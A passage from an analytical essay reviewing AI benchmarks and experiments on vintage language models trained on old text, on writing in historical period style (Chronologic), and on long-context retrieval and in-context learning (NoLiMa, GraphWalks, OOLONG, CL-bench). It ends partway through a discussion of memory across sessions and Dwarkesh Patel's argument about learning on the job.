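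We would learn much less from a failure. Almost every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to find general relativity, and they were generally intelligent. Old text is also scarce. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, which they think is enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A cutoff of 1911 would leave less. Unless developers learn to get much more from the same amount of text, a failure would be evidence about models like those of 2022, but very little evidence about the best current ones.

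talkie can't take the test, because general relativity was already well known by 1930. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, made a related attempt with Machina Mirabilis, a model trained only on text from before 1900. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper's summary of reporting by *Nature*, describes the results. Hla told the model about physical observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and hoped for quantum theory and both of Einstein's theories of relativity. The model mostly failed, and tended to imitate the wording of old physics without grasping how the phenomena were related.

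It did once generate the idea that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But physicists in the 1890s were already discussing whether X-rays were pulses in the ether, so the phrase may have come from its training text. Hla also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, who can't tell gravity from acceleration. That thought experiment contains one of the main ideas behind general relativity, but the model still didn't arrive at the theory.

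Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind had predicted this kind of failure in January 2026. The argument in Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, runs as follows:

1. A theory such as general relativity starts from axioms, which are assumptions that nobody has proved.
2. Deduction can't supply the axioms, because it only works out what follows from them.
3. Induction, or generalising from data, couldn't have supplied them either, because in Einstein's day hardly any data contradicted Newton.
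4. So the axioms had to come from abduction, the invention of a new explanation.
5. Language models lack a mechanism for abduction of this kind, so they can't make the jump.

The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* gives the history behind the third step. The one known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had explained by proposing an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. Zahavy thinks a system trained to reduce its errors would have done the same, because it would have had no large error to learn from.

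The argument is weak where it moves from data to reasons. Einstein did have a reason to replace Newton's theory, because Newtonian gravity acts instantly while special relativity allows nothing to travel faster than light. Physicists had written about this conflict between the two theories by 1911, so a model could find it in its training text without any new measurements. The test would show whether the model would do anything useful with the conflict, and calling language models "structurally incapable" of doing so assumes the answer. Zahavy concedes that a modern model could probably derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions.

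An experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues is better evidence for Zahavy's worry. As 张 reports, they gave an AI model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws, hoping it would arrive at the law of gravitation. The model learned something about the orbits, but it produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system. But it was a specialised model of orbits, so the result may not apply to models trained on physics texts.

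In science, a simpler way to rule out memorised answers is to set problems that nobody has solved. In May 2026 an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mullainathan called this real conceptual progress, though the proof combined ideas already in the literature. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) describes a more doubtful example from physics, an 83-page preprint on quantum gravity that the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran wrote with extensive help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. One physicist pointed out problems that the AI had introduced, and the mathematician Peter Woit called it a "publicity stunt". Because a person directed the work, this case can't show what the model would have found alone.

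### Writing as somebody in 1861

The claim that models can't reason from within a past period is about whether they can answer as an educated person of the time would have, which doesn't take the genius needed to rediscover relativity. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 866 questions based on 187 English texts from 1831 to 1930. The texts include diaries, trial records, textbooks and novels, and the team deliberately added women's writing, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, and books published in cities such as Bombay and Tokyo.

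Each question comes with a description of who is writing and when. One is about how central the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, and the correct answer is the view of Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian, in 1922. Basu wrote that Indians had introduced Western education themselves, well before Macaulay's memorandum. A British government report of 1882 gave Macaulay much more credit. That answer is wrong here because it isn't Basu's, even though people of the period did give it.

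There are 359 fill-in questions, where the model supplies a missing sentence or phrase, and 273 writing questions, which ask for a passage or a line of dialogue. The other 234 test knowledge and inference, and some of them are trick questions. One asks for the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna according to a 1924 radio handbook. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information, because nobody had invented the antenna yet.

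Underwood and colleagues avoided famous books and checked whether four models had memorised the texts by asking them to fill in obscure names. The models got none right in 240 attempts. The four included GPT-5.4 but not the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, so the result is only indirect evidence that GPT-6 Astra had not memorised the texts.

### Two scores and two rankings

Researchers can score the test by comparing the probability a model assigns to the authentic answer with those it assigns to several wrong ones. This works only for models whose probabilities they can inspect, which excludes most commercial models. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model assigned the highest probability to an authentic answer.

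| Model | Fill-in | Writing | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B with extra training on old books | 36.2 | 14.9 | 34.4 |
| talkie's modern twin | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.8 | 8.8 | 38.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6 | 9.5 | 37.0 |

talkie came first in every column, and also by the Brier score, which measures the error in a model's probabilities. The comparison with its twin is especially useful because the two models share a design. Training on old text more than doubled the fill-in score.

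Part of the advantage comes from style. A medical textbook from 1888 says, "The real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke." A modern model would be more likely to write that the "primary driver" of blood flow is the heart's contraction. It may assign the modern sentence a higher probability even if it could tell which one came from 1888. For this reason, some modern models score below chance on the longer answers.

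The other way is to let the model write its own answer and have a judge, in this case a version of Claude, compare it with authentic ones. For 520 of the questions, an answer passes if the judge thinks it at least as good as the authentic one. The remaining 346, including all the writing questions, get partial credit. The judge compares the model's answer with each authentic and wrong answer in turn, and a statistical model turns the wins and losses into a strength θ, much as chess ratings do. The probability that answer i beats answer j is

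P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

The score then depends on how far the answer falls below the average strength of the authentic passages. In one question, an American army engineer in 1861 discusses whether rifled guns will replace smooth-bore guns in coastal forts. The two authentic passages had strengths of +4.33 and +1.40, an average of about 2.9. GPT-4o's answer had a strength of −1.65 and earned 16 points out of 100. The answer said both kinds of gun would coexist "until rifled technology matures further". Underwood and colleagues think this phrase probably counted against the answer, since an engineer in 1861 didn't know that rifled guns would win.

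A passage by Claude Opus 5 that the team used as one of the wrong answers was much better. Its strength of +1.34 was almost equal to that of the weaker authentic passage, and the editors mainly complained that it summed up the engineer's argument too neatly.

| Model | Fill-in | Writing | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 |
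| Kimi K3 | 85.7 | 66.6 | 94.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.8 | 60.9 | 98.2 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.1 | 20.2 | 50.2 |
| talkie, conversational version | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |

The rankings differ partly because the commercial models appear only in this second table, and partly because the two tables use different methods. Qwen 2.5 72B did worse than talkie in every column of the first table but much better here on fill-in and knowledge questions. Probabilities show whether a model's predictions match the writing of a period. Free answers also let reasoning models work through a question first, and they require a model to follow complicated instructions, which talkie does badly.

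Underwood and colleagues chose to set the writing scale so that an average authentic passage scores 90, which makes 71.4 look fairly close. Without that choice, the average for authentic passages would have been somewhere between 33 and 65. Differences between models are more meaningful, because the team checked them against six human readers. Every ten points adds about five percentage points to the chance that a reader prefers the higher-scoring model, so readers would prefer GPT-6 Astra's answer to GPT-4o's about 73% of the time. Gaps below 11 points are not statistically reliable, so the top four models are effectively tied on writing.

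The remaining faults are mostly exaggerations, such as using "thee" and "thou" where they don't belong and making female characters too pious. When GPT-6 Astra is asked to write as if in 1884, its prose usually dates to within four years of the target, closer than talkie's. talkie's answers sound about 13 years too modern on average, probably because more of its training text comes from the later decades. Training a model on text from the whole period doesn't teach it to distinguish the 1840s from the 1920s.

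### The wrong context

A model could still score high by writing generic old-fashioned prose and ignoring the description of the writer. To check for this, Underwood and colleagues shuffled the descriptions so that GPT-5.4 got each question with the wrong one. Its score fell from 89.9 to 83.7 on fill-in questions, from 93.1 to 85.9 on knowledge and inference, and from 68.0 to 54.3 on writing.

GPT-5.4's score dropped when the descriptions were shuffled, which is direct evidence against the claim that models fail to use information they are given. But even with the wrong descriptions it scored 54.3, higher than the 44.0 GPT-4.1 scored with the right ones. The questions evidently reveal a lot about the period, and much of the writing score doesn't depend on knowing who is supposed to be speaking. A run with no descriptions would show how much of the drop comes from losing useful information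 and how much from following misleading information.

The team also took each model's answers that had scored below half marks and asked the same model to choose between its own answer and an authentic one. The reasoning models chose the authentic answer 71% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They can evidently recognise something about period writing that they fail to produce.

This skill doesn't immediately give users better answers, because a user who asks for a lost point of view has no authentic passage for the model to compare with its own answer. The models may also have been spotting machine-written prose more than a poor fit with the period. To test whether the skill is useful in practice, researchers could ask a model to write ten answers and pick the best, then compare its choice with human readers' judgements.

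### Does knowing what happened next help?

Based on these results, Underwood and colleagues suggest that the first plausible historical chatbots may come from more self-conscious reflection by models that know the later history, and not from "blinding models to ensure naïveté". They cite the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, who argued in *Truth and Method* that we understand the past through a "fusion of horizons", not by reconstructing it in pure form. In this fusion, the interpreter's world meets the world of the text and the differences between them become visible.

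This argument has some merit. A later reader can notice what people took for granted, because it has since changed. A vintage model asked what was peculiar about the 1920s has nothing later to compare them with. Someone who knows that rifled guns prevailed can also see that the engineer's doubts in 1861 need explaining.

But the same knowledge spoiled GPT-4o's answer about the guns, and the scores don't show that hindsight helps. GPT-6 Astra beats talkie at writing in period style, but it is also far more capable in general. The comparison between talkie and its twin comes closest to isolating the effect of the training text, and there the model without later knowledge won in every column. That comparison rewards old-fashioned style, so it isn't decisive either. A better test of Gadamer's idea would give both models the same training in conversation and then let them write freely.

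Results from the small Qwen model suggest a compromise, which is to give a modern model some extra training on old text. Training it on 119 old books, less than a ten-thousandth as much text as talkie's, raised its score on fill-in questions from 8.6 to 36.2. This brought it close to talkie on those questions, though it stayed well behind on the other two kinds. It kept its knowledge of later history.

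Vintage models may also be better at correcting a modern reader's picture of the past. In an experiment, Yakura and colleagues had 240 people talk to either talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict its moral judgements. Those who talked to talkie became less inclined to think that people used to be more moral than they are now. The two models differ in much more than their cutoffs, as the team acknowledges, so the effect may not come from talkie's lack of training data about later events. And talkie does not show what people in 1930 actually believed, because its sources are published texts, which over-represent the educated and the well-off.

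Which kind of model to use depends on the question. For judging whether Carter's advisers could, in 1979, have doubted the Soviet brigade's arrival date, the best choice would be a model whose training text stops in August of that year, because the training text of any later model may include Vance's memoirs. Having those memoirs in the training text helps a model explain to a student why nobody in Washington thought to ask about the date.

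## Experiments with long documents and unfamiliar rules

GPT-5.4 made some use of the short descriptions of historical writers that Underwood and colleagues gave it. People at work often give a model much more text, such as a contract, a manual or a year of correspondence. The model then has to find the relevant passages, combine them correctly, and sometimes follow rules that contradict what it learned in training. A model can be good at one of these tasks and bad at another, so it helps to test them separately.

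### How attention works

A language model draws on supplied text through a mechanism called attention. For every token, the model computes a query, a key and a value, each of which is a list of numbers. Roughly, the query encodes what information would help at that point in the text, the key encodes what kind of information a token offers, and the value carries the information itself. The model compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens before it. To compare two lists, it multiplies them number by number and adds up the products. A higher total, s, means a better match. The model then converts the totals into weights that sum to 1:

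wᵢ = e^sᵢ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₙ)

Finally, it mixes the values in proportion to these weights, so a token with a weight of 42% supplies 42% of the mix.

Suppose someone asks a model when the Soviet brigade arrived in Cuba. To keep the arithmetic simple, each passage counts as a single token. The passage that gives the date scores 4, passages about other Soviet units in Cuba score 2, and passages about the sugar harvest score 0. With ten passages about other units, the weight on the passage with the date is e⁴ / (e⁴ + 10e²) = 54.6 / (54.6 + 73.9) = 42%.

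| Number of distractors | Weight on the right passage, similar distractors | Weight on the right passage, unrelated distractors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 98% |
| 10 | 42% | 85% |
| 100 | 7% | 35% |

The right passage scores 4 in every row, but it loses weight because all the weights have to sum to 1. A model can make up for this by scoring the right passage higher. Each time the number of distractors grows tenfold, the gap in scores has to grow by about 2.3 to keep the weight the same. A real model also repeats the calculation many times, in parallel and in successive layers, so a small weight in one place doesn't mean the model misses the passage.

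*UNREAL* (2026) measured how distractors affect a model's score on a long-document test. Every prompt included the passage with the answer. The other passages were either random or retrieved by a search for the question. The retrieved passages lowered the score more than the random ones, and the difference grew as the prompt included more of them. This is a problem for retrieval, because a search that goes slightly wrong returns this kind of distractor. Selecting passages can still help, since on another collection the model did better with selected passages than with the full text.

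### Advertised and usable length

A model's advertised window is the largest number of tokens it accepts, but the model may not use them all well. Longer texts usually contain more distractors, and earlier research cited in *CLBench-V* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that models make less use of evidence in the middle of a long input. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) makes a stronger claim in its title. If that claim is right, a better search tool won't fully solve the problem unless it also shortens what the model has to read.

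The usable length is better defined as the length up to which a model keeps most of the score it gets on short texts. This length depends on the task. The same model might reliably find a name in 500,000 tokens but start making mistakes at 20,000 when it compares the clauses of a contract.

### Finding one sentence

In the simplest long-document test, a model must answer a question about one sentence (the needle) hidden in a long text about something else (the haystack). In the best-known version, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023, the needle recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, and the question was about the best thing to do in San Francisco. Early models missed the needle at some text lengths and positions, but in 2024 Google reported near-perfect recall for Gemini 1.5 across a million tokens.

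*VTCBench* (2025) describes the test as useful for checking that a context window works, but not for measuring understanding. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) adds that one planted sentence can hold only limited evidence and is easy to spot because it is unrelated to the text around it. The question also tends to repeat words from the planted sentence, so a model can succeed by matching "San Francisco" in the question with "San Francisco" in the text.

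NoLiMa, short for "no literal matching", removes the words that the question and the needle share. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the needle is "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The model has to know from its weights that the opera house is in Dresden, and make that connection when almost nothing in the question points to the sentence. Ali Modarressi and colleagues, who designed the test, reported in 2025 that GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short texts but 69.7% at 32,000 tokens.

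More recent results for two small models show how much the missing words matter. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested them at the same lengths on NoLiMa and on a question-answering task called QA-1.

| Model and test | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, QA-1 | 86.4% | 82.4% | 80.8% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7% | 32.9% | 27.2% | 17.2% |
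| Qwen3-4B, QA-1 | 85.2% | 80.0% | 77.0% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 4.0% |

Qwen3-4B kept 88% of its short-text score on QA-1 but only 13% on NoLiMa. The first result alone would suggest that the model could use 32,000 tokens fairly well. Both models in the table are far weaker than GPT-6 Astra, so the table provides little evidence about the best current models.

In the same experiments, a method that changes how the model handles word positions, depending on the question, raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score at 32,000 tokens from 17.2% to 29.1%. The method presumably adds no facts about opera houses, so the model must have failed to find the sentence in some of the original failures. LLMLingua-2, a tool that shortens the text before the model reads it, made both models perform worse, and cut Qwen2.5-7B's score on QA-1 at 4,000 tokens from 86.4% to 56.2%. It drops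 words without reference to the question, but what matters in a text depends on what someone wants to know. Dennett's robots had the same problem on a larger scale.

### Similar items and chains of links

OpenAI's MRCR test uses distractors that are almost identical to the target. The model reads a long conversation in which the user keeps asking for short pieces of writing, several of them on the same subject and in the same form. It might then have to reproduce the third of eight poems about tapirs. All eight have the same subject and form, so the model also has to keep track of their order. A lawyer needs a similar ability when a file contains eight drafts of one agreement.

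The newsletter The Aggregate Digest reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 74.0 out of 100 on the version with eight similar items. The figure is second-hand, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.5 as its flagship, but the score suggests that strong models still confuse near-duplicates fairly often.

GraphWalks, also from OpenAI, requires the model to follow links. It lists thousands of one-way connections between meaningless labels. A tiny version would be A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E and F→D. In one kind of question, the model must find the labels exactly two steps from A, which are D and E. In the other, it must find the "parents" of D, which are B and F. A model can find parents by looking for every connection that ends in D. To find the labels two steps from A, it must first find B and C, then look for the connections that start from them.

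Errors therefore add up. If a model follows each link correctly 95% of the time, it gets through 20 links without a mistake only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). When OpenAI introduced the test in April 2025, its GPT-4.1 got 19% on walking questions and 25% on parent questions, both longer than 128,000 tokens. According to The Aggregate Digest, GPT-5.5 got 45.4% and 58.5%. Assuming that the test stayed the same, both scores more than doubled, but walking remained the harder task.

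Meaningless labels stop a model from using what it learned in training, but they also make the test unlike most reading. A person following a correspondence through an archive can use names, dates and common sense to notice a mistake.

### Questions about a whole text

Some questions can't be answered from any single passage. *One Thousand and One Pairs* introduces NoCha, a test that uses claims readers wrote about novels. The claims come in pairs that differ in one detail, one true and the other false. One claim might be that a woman forgave her brother before she learned that he had sold the family house, and the other that she forgave him afterwards. Checking them could require reading several chapters, and most of the books were too recent for models to have been trained on much writing about them.

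A model gets credit only if it judges both claims correctly, so guessing scores 25%. The best model in 2024, GPT-4o, scored 55.8%. If it judged each claim independently, it got about 75% of individual claims right (0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.56). Pairing serves the same purpose as in the car-wash questions, since a model that accepts every plausible claim scores zero.

OOLONG, a benchmark that Amanda Bertsch and colleagues released in 2025, tests whether models can count things across a long text. For example, a model might read thousands of text messages and say whether more of them are spam or genuine. Each message is easy to classify, but the model has to classify all of them and keep count. Retrieval doesn't help, because every message is relevant. At 128,000 tokens, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored below 50%.

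The models tested on OOLONG were from 2025 and answered directly. An agent with a code tool could go through the messages in batches and keep a running total. A low score on OOLONG is therefore a reason not to ask for a total in one reading, but it doesn't show that a system with better tools would fail.

### New rules and new knowledge

Reading tests mostly cover what a text contains. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at Tencent and Fudan University, released CL-bench in February 2026 to test whether models can learn something new from a text and then apply it. It has 500 contexts, 1,899 tasks and 31,607 marking criteria. Experts took about 20 hours to write each context with its tasks.

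The experts kept models from relying on memory in three ways. They invented material, such as the laws of a fictional country. They altered real material, for example by changing historical events or scientific definitions. And they used specialised or very recent documents that models were unlikely to have seen much of. Everything a model needs is in the supplied text, which is rarely true in office work. The inputs average 10,400 tokens and never exceed 65,000, so they fit easily into current models' context windows.

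The test has four kinds of task. In the first, the model applies specialist knowledge, for instance to advise on a dispute. In the second, it uses a system of rules, such as those of a new game or programming language. In the third, it follows a procedure from a manual, and in the fourth, it works out a pattern from data or acts in a simulated environment. Just over half of the tasks depend on the answers to earlier ones.

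| Model | All tasks | Specialist knowledge | Rule systems | Procedures | Data and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7% | 25.3% | 23.7% | 23.8% | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1% | 23.7% | 19.0% | 22.6% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1% | 18.6% | 17.2% | 21.4% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8% | 15.5% | 17.7% | 16.4% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2% | 13.6% | 13.8% | 14.2% | 8.0% |

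The ten models in the study averaged 17.2%. GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5.1, and Dou and colleagues found that it often broke explicit constraints in the text. More reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score only slightly, from 21.2% to 23.7%.

The results on law are especially relevant to judgement. All the models solved more than 29% of tasks that required them to find and apply written provisions. They did much worse at advising on complicated disputes, where they had to decide which people and evidence mattered. Qwen 3 Max scored more than 25 percentage points lower on these disputes.

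### One task and its thirteen criteria

The low score of 23.7% depends heavily on how the test counts a success. One task supplies a table of an electron's positions over time as it spirals through a magnetic field. The user asks for the angle at which the electron entered the field, to three significant figures. The system prompt, which sets general instructions, also requires a brief rationale and a fixed first line.

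GPT-5.2 took the first time step in the table, 1.43 × 10⁻¹¹ seconds. In that time the electron moved 6.49 × 10⁻⁵ metres in the x direction, 8.17 × 10⁻⁷ in y and 1.27 × 10⁻⁴ in z. Dividing each distance by the time gives speeds of 4.54 million, 0.057 million and 8.91 million metres per second. The field points along z, so the speed across it is √(4.54² + 0.057²) = 4.54 million. The angle is therefore

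θ = arctan(4.54 / 8.91) = 27.0°

This is correct, but GPT-5.2 failed the task. It met 11 of the 13 criteria, including the right angle, the right precision and a shown calculation. It didn't state the units of the columns or explain why it took the field to lie along z, which it could have done by pointing out that z grows steadily with time. Criticising the missing explanation is fair, since the prompt asked for a rationale. Criticising the missing units is rather pedantic, because anyone can work them out from the answer's speeds, which are in metres per second.

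A task counts as solved only if the answer meets every criterion, and the average task has about 17. If a model met each criterion with probability p, independently of the others, it would solve a task with n criteria with probability

P = pⁿ

If a task has 17 criteria and a model has an independent 90% chance of meeting each one, it meets them all, and so solves the task, 0.9¹⁷ = 17% of the time. With a 95% chance, it solves 42% of tasks. On this assumption, GPT-5.1's score of 23.7% corresponds to meeting about 92% of criteria. The true figure is probably lower, because failures cluster on hard tasks, but it must be far above 23.7%.

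The scoring rule also has a large effect in *CL-bench Life* (2026), a sister test from the same two institutions that uses everyday material such as group chats, notes and bank statements. The best model, GPT-5.4, solved 19% of tasks under the strict rule, but about 77% when an answer had to meet only 60% or more of the criteria. The ranking of the models barely changed.

The strict rule makes more sense for some tasks than for others. In another CL-bench task, the user of a drone delivery system wants an urgent shipment of hazardous material and demands a function that skips the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro identified that the manual contains no such function and refused to use it. But its alternative left out the mandatory request for airspace clearance, along with the drone's number and destination. The answer met two of the four criteria, but half marks would be too generous because nobody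 could safely use it.

The marking also relies on a language model, GPT-5.1, which judges its own answers as well as other models'. Dou and colleagues report that it agreed with two other judges more than 90% of the time, and that people who checked 100 of its verdicts found over 90% accurate. But if models solve 20% of tasks, even a judge that failed every answer would be right 80% of the time. *CL-bench Life* reports a better statistic, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Its judges scored between 0.71 and 0.77, which is good enough to rank models but leaves some uncertainty about individual tasks.

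CL-bench tested whether models could solve its tasks from memory by running GPT-5.1 on 1,000 of them without the supplied texts, and the model solved 0.9%. This is convincing evidence that the tasks depend on the texts, but not that they all require learning new rules. Finding the electron's angle, for example, requires the supplied table, but the physics is in ordinary textbooks.

CL-bench has no human scores either. Dou and colleagues explain that the experts who wrote the material can't take the test fairly, and other people may lack the background. They suggest giving novices the same study material and a fixed time to learn it. That comparison would be especially useful because a new employee with a 60-page manual would probably miss some of 17 criteria too.

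### Ignoring a text and misusing it

Dou and colleagues sorted the failures into types. A model "ignores" the context if its answer leaves out a necessary fact or constraint, and "misuses" the context if it uses the information but misreads it or combines it wrongly. One answer can contain both failures. The table compares the best model on each of the two tests.

| Share of failed answers with each fault | GPT-5.1 on CL-bench | GPT-5.4 on CL-bench Life |
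|---|---|---|
| Ignored part of the context | 55.3% | 36.0% |
| Misused the context | 61.5% | 79.7% |
| Wrong format | 35.3% | 13.2% |
| Refused to answer | 1.4% | 1.5% |

On CL-bench, stronger models tended to ignore the context less, but every model misused it in at least 60% of its failures. The two columns cover different tests and different models, so they can't show that GPT-5.4 reads more carefully than GPT-5.1. They do suggest that models have trouble using information correctly as well as noticing it.

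The group chats in *CL-bench Life* provide an example of a model misusing context. In one Slack channel, three colleagues, Alice, Brenda and Clara, answer questions about recipes and gardening. Alice created the channel and wrote its rules, but Clara makes the final decisions. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly identified Alice as the senior person and Clara as her subordinate, and got the rest of the reporting structure wrong too. Confusion over who had authority was the most common error in the group chats. People can infer a hierarchy from who settles arguments, even if nobody states it. This comes close to the unwritten context that critics have in mind, although here the evidence was in the text.

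Models did even worse on long personal records. GPT-5.4 did best, but it solved only 10.4% of tasks based on material such as workout logs. One task is to work out which muscles an injury affected and whether the person has recovered or just reached a plateau. In another, based on four months of bank statements, GPT-5.4 identified convenience stores as the main drain on someone's money but got the monthly totals wrong.

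Length doesn't reliably explain these failures. On CL-bench, most models' scores fell from between 25% and 35% on contexts under 4,000 tokens to between 5% and 10% on those over 32,000, where GPT-5.1 scored highest, at 16.2%. (One passage in the paper also compares contexts over 120,000 tokens, which can't be right if the longest input has 65,000.) But the experts didn't write the same tasks at different lengths. The tasks on data and simulation were the hardest and also had the longest inputs on average, so part of the decline may come from the kind of task. On CL-bench Life, GPT-5.4 did best on the longest contexts, solving 23.1% of tasks over 32,000 tokens.

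Later scores are only slightly higher. BestHub's *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Your Daily Life?* reports a run of CL-bench Life with 12 models, in which GPT-5.5 came first with 22.2%. For the original test, AnotherWrapper's *Cl Bench Leaderboard* gives Tencent's Hy3 23.8%, almost the same as GPT-5.1's score when the test was published. Tencent helped to create the test, so an independent run of Hy3 would be useful. The *CL-bench* page from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, takes its results from the public leaderboard rather than running the test itself. AnotherWrapper lists scores for only three models, which don't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so the scores don't show that progress has stopped.

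### Three levels of using a text

Wei and colleagues divided tasks into three levels to try to locate failures more precisely. At the first level, context grounding, a model has to find and read the evidence. At the second, new information application, it uses new facts with skills it already has. At the third, new knowledge learning, it has to learn a rule, procedure or conclusion from the material. The 3,443 items include images such as maps, charts and scanned pages.

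They give one example of failure at each level. In the first, the model has to find a street sign headed "Zone Leidseplein", add the number on it to 2011, and give China's economic growth in the first quarter of the resulting year. The number is 14, so the year is 2025 and the answer is 5.4%. The model read 102 from a different sign, correctly added it to 2011 to get 2113, and found no growth figure for that year.

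In the second example, a model found the right opinion-poll chart but gave 33% instead of 18% because it read a value for the wrong group or answer. The third example concerns a scientific paper with an inconsistency in a diagram. A step in the method removes noise from a network, so the network should look different afterwards. The model did not work out that the network should change, and only moved the step to another place in the diagram.

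| Model | Grounding | New information | New knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-30B | 30.8% | 13.1% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.0% | 28.1% | 6.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17.6% | 25.8% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 15.1% | 29.5% | 19.6% |

The levels are a sensible way to think about failures, but the scores measure those failures poorly. Wei and colleagues call the levels cumulative, since a model can't use evidence it hasn't found. Yet five of the six models did better at the second level than at the first. The levels use different datasets, and finding a detail in a crowded photograph can be harder than using a figure from a report.

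InternVL3.5's overall lead, with a score of 28.5%, also looks doubtful. It comes largely from one multiple-choice set, which makes up almost a third of the items. InternVL3.5 got 48% on that set, while the other five models got between 9% and 16%, which is worse than guessing if the questions have four options. This suggests a problem with the format or scoring of the answers. InternVL3.5 also scored zero on the financial reports, because they were longer than its context window.

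In 581 of the 677 items at the third level, a model must infer a medical paper's findings from the text before its results section. This is closer to predicting an experiment's results than to learning a rule. The model loses a point for each unsupported finding. If a paper has six findings, a model that lists eight and gets five right scores (5 − 3)/6 = 33%, the same as one that lists only two and gets both right. The other 96 items come from CL-bench, with tables turned into images, and are a much better test of learning from context. Qwen3.6-27B solved nine of them, GPT-5.4 solved one, and the other four models solved none.

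### When the text contradicts the weights

A model might also find and understand a passage but still answer from what it learned in training. Wei and colleagues list this "prior override" among six kinds of failure, but don't say how often it occurs. CL-bench includes altered facts that should cause it, but Dou and colleagues don't report a separate score for them. Their error types don't identify it either, because a model can give the same answer whether it overlooks a new rule or falls back on the old one.

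In one of their cases, a system prompt sets up a fitness assistant for women aged 18 to 70 and tells it to confirm the user's age before giving advice. A user writes that she wants to get on the netball team and may ask her mother to buy her a weight-loss drug online. Gemini 3 Pro asked whether she was between 18 and 70 and declined to advise on the drug, but gave her nutritional advice in the same reply. It had clearly found the rule about age. Perhaps a trained habit of being helpful overrode the rule, or perhaps the model didn't understand that it had to wait for an answer. It also missed the significance of her mentioning her mother, which would have made most people suspect that she was under 18.

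*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) uses a design that can separate these explanations. It adds a second planted sentence to NoLiMa. This sentence either agrees with the model's prior knowledge or contradicts it, and the model has to cite the sentences that support its answer. For example, the text might say that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House and, many pages later, that the opera house is in Vienna. If the model can't identify who has been to Vienna and cites neither sentence, it probably failed to find them. If it cites both but names the wrong person, it failed to combine them. If it cites both but answers that the opera house is in Dresden, its prior knowledge has overridden the text.

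By that standard, the evidence for failures of retrieval and combination is much better than the evidence for prior override. NoLiMa and MRCR mainly show failures of retrieval, while GraphWalks, NoCha and OOLONG show failures of combination. Most of the misuse errors in everyday records are also failures of combination, and even the best models still fail often on those records. Prior override certainly happens, and it may explain why some models recommend walking to the car wash, but the long-document tests have not shown how common it is.

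A model should follow some statements in a text and question others. If a company's manual defines a working day as ten hours, the model should use ten. But if a memo in the file says that Kennedy got every Soviet soldier out of Cuba in 1962, a model that accepts it repeats Senator Stone's mistake. A historian would want the model to point out that the memo conflicts with the historical record. CL-bench rewards models for adhering to the text, so it can't distinguish a model that weighs evidence from one that accepts whatever it reads. Researchers could test this by supplying the same false statement twice, once as a rule to follow and once as a claim in a source, and checking whether the model treats the two differently.

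## Tests of memory across sessions

A model can follow a manual perfectly in one conversation and retain none of it in the next. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) based a widely discussed argument on this limitation. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays, and rated them five out of ten. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and working out what the audience liked. The models didn't improve this way, however often he corrected them.

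### The argument about learning on the job

Patel's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Employees are valuable mainly because they build up context and learn from their mistakes, and only partly because they are clever.
2. Using a model doesn't change its weights, so what it picks up in a session is lost afterwards.
3. Users can pass lessons on only as written instructions, which can't convey most of what practice teaches.
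4. Models will therefore do many separate tasks fairly well without being able to replace employees.

He supports the third step with an analogy to teaching the saxophone. Each student gets one attempt, then the teacher writes down what went wrong and hands the notes to a new student. No set of notes would be good enough for the new student to play Charlie Parker after reading them.

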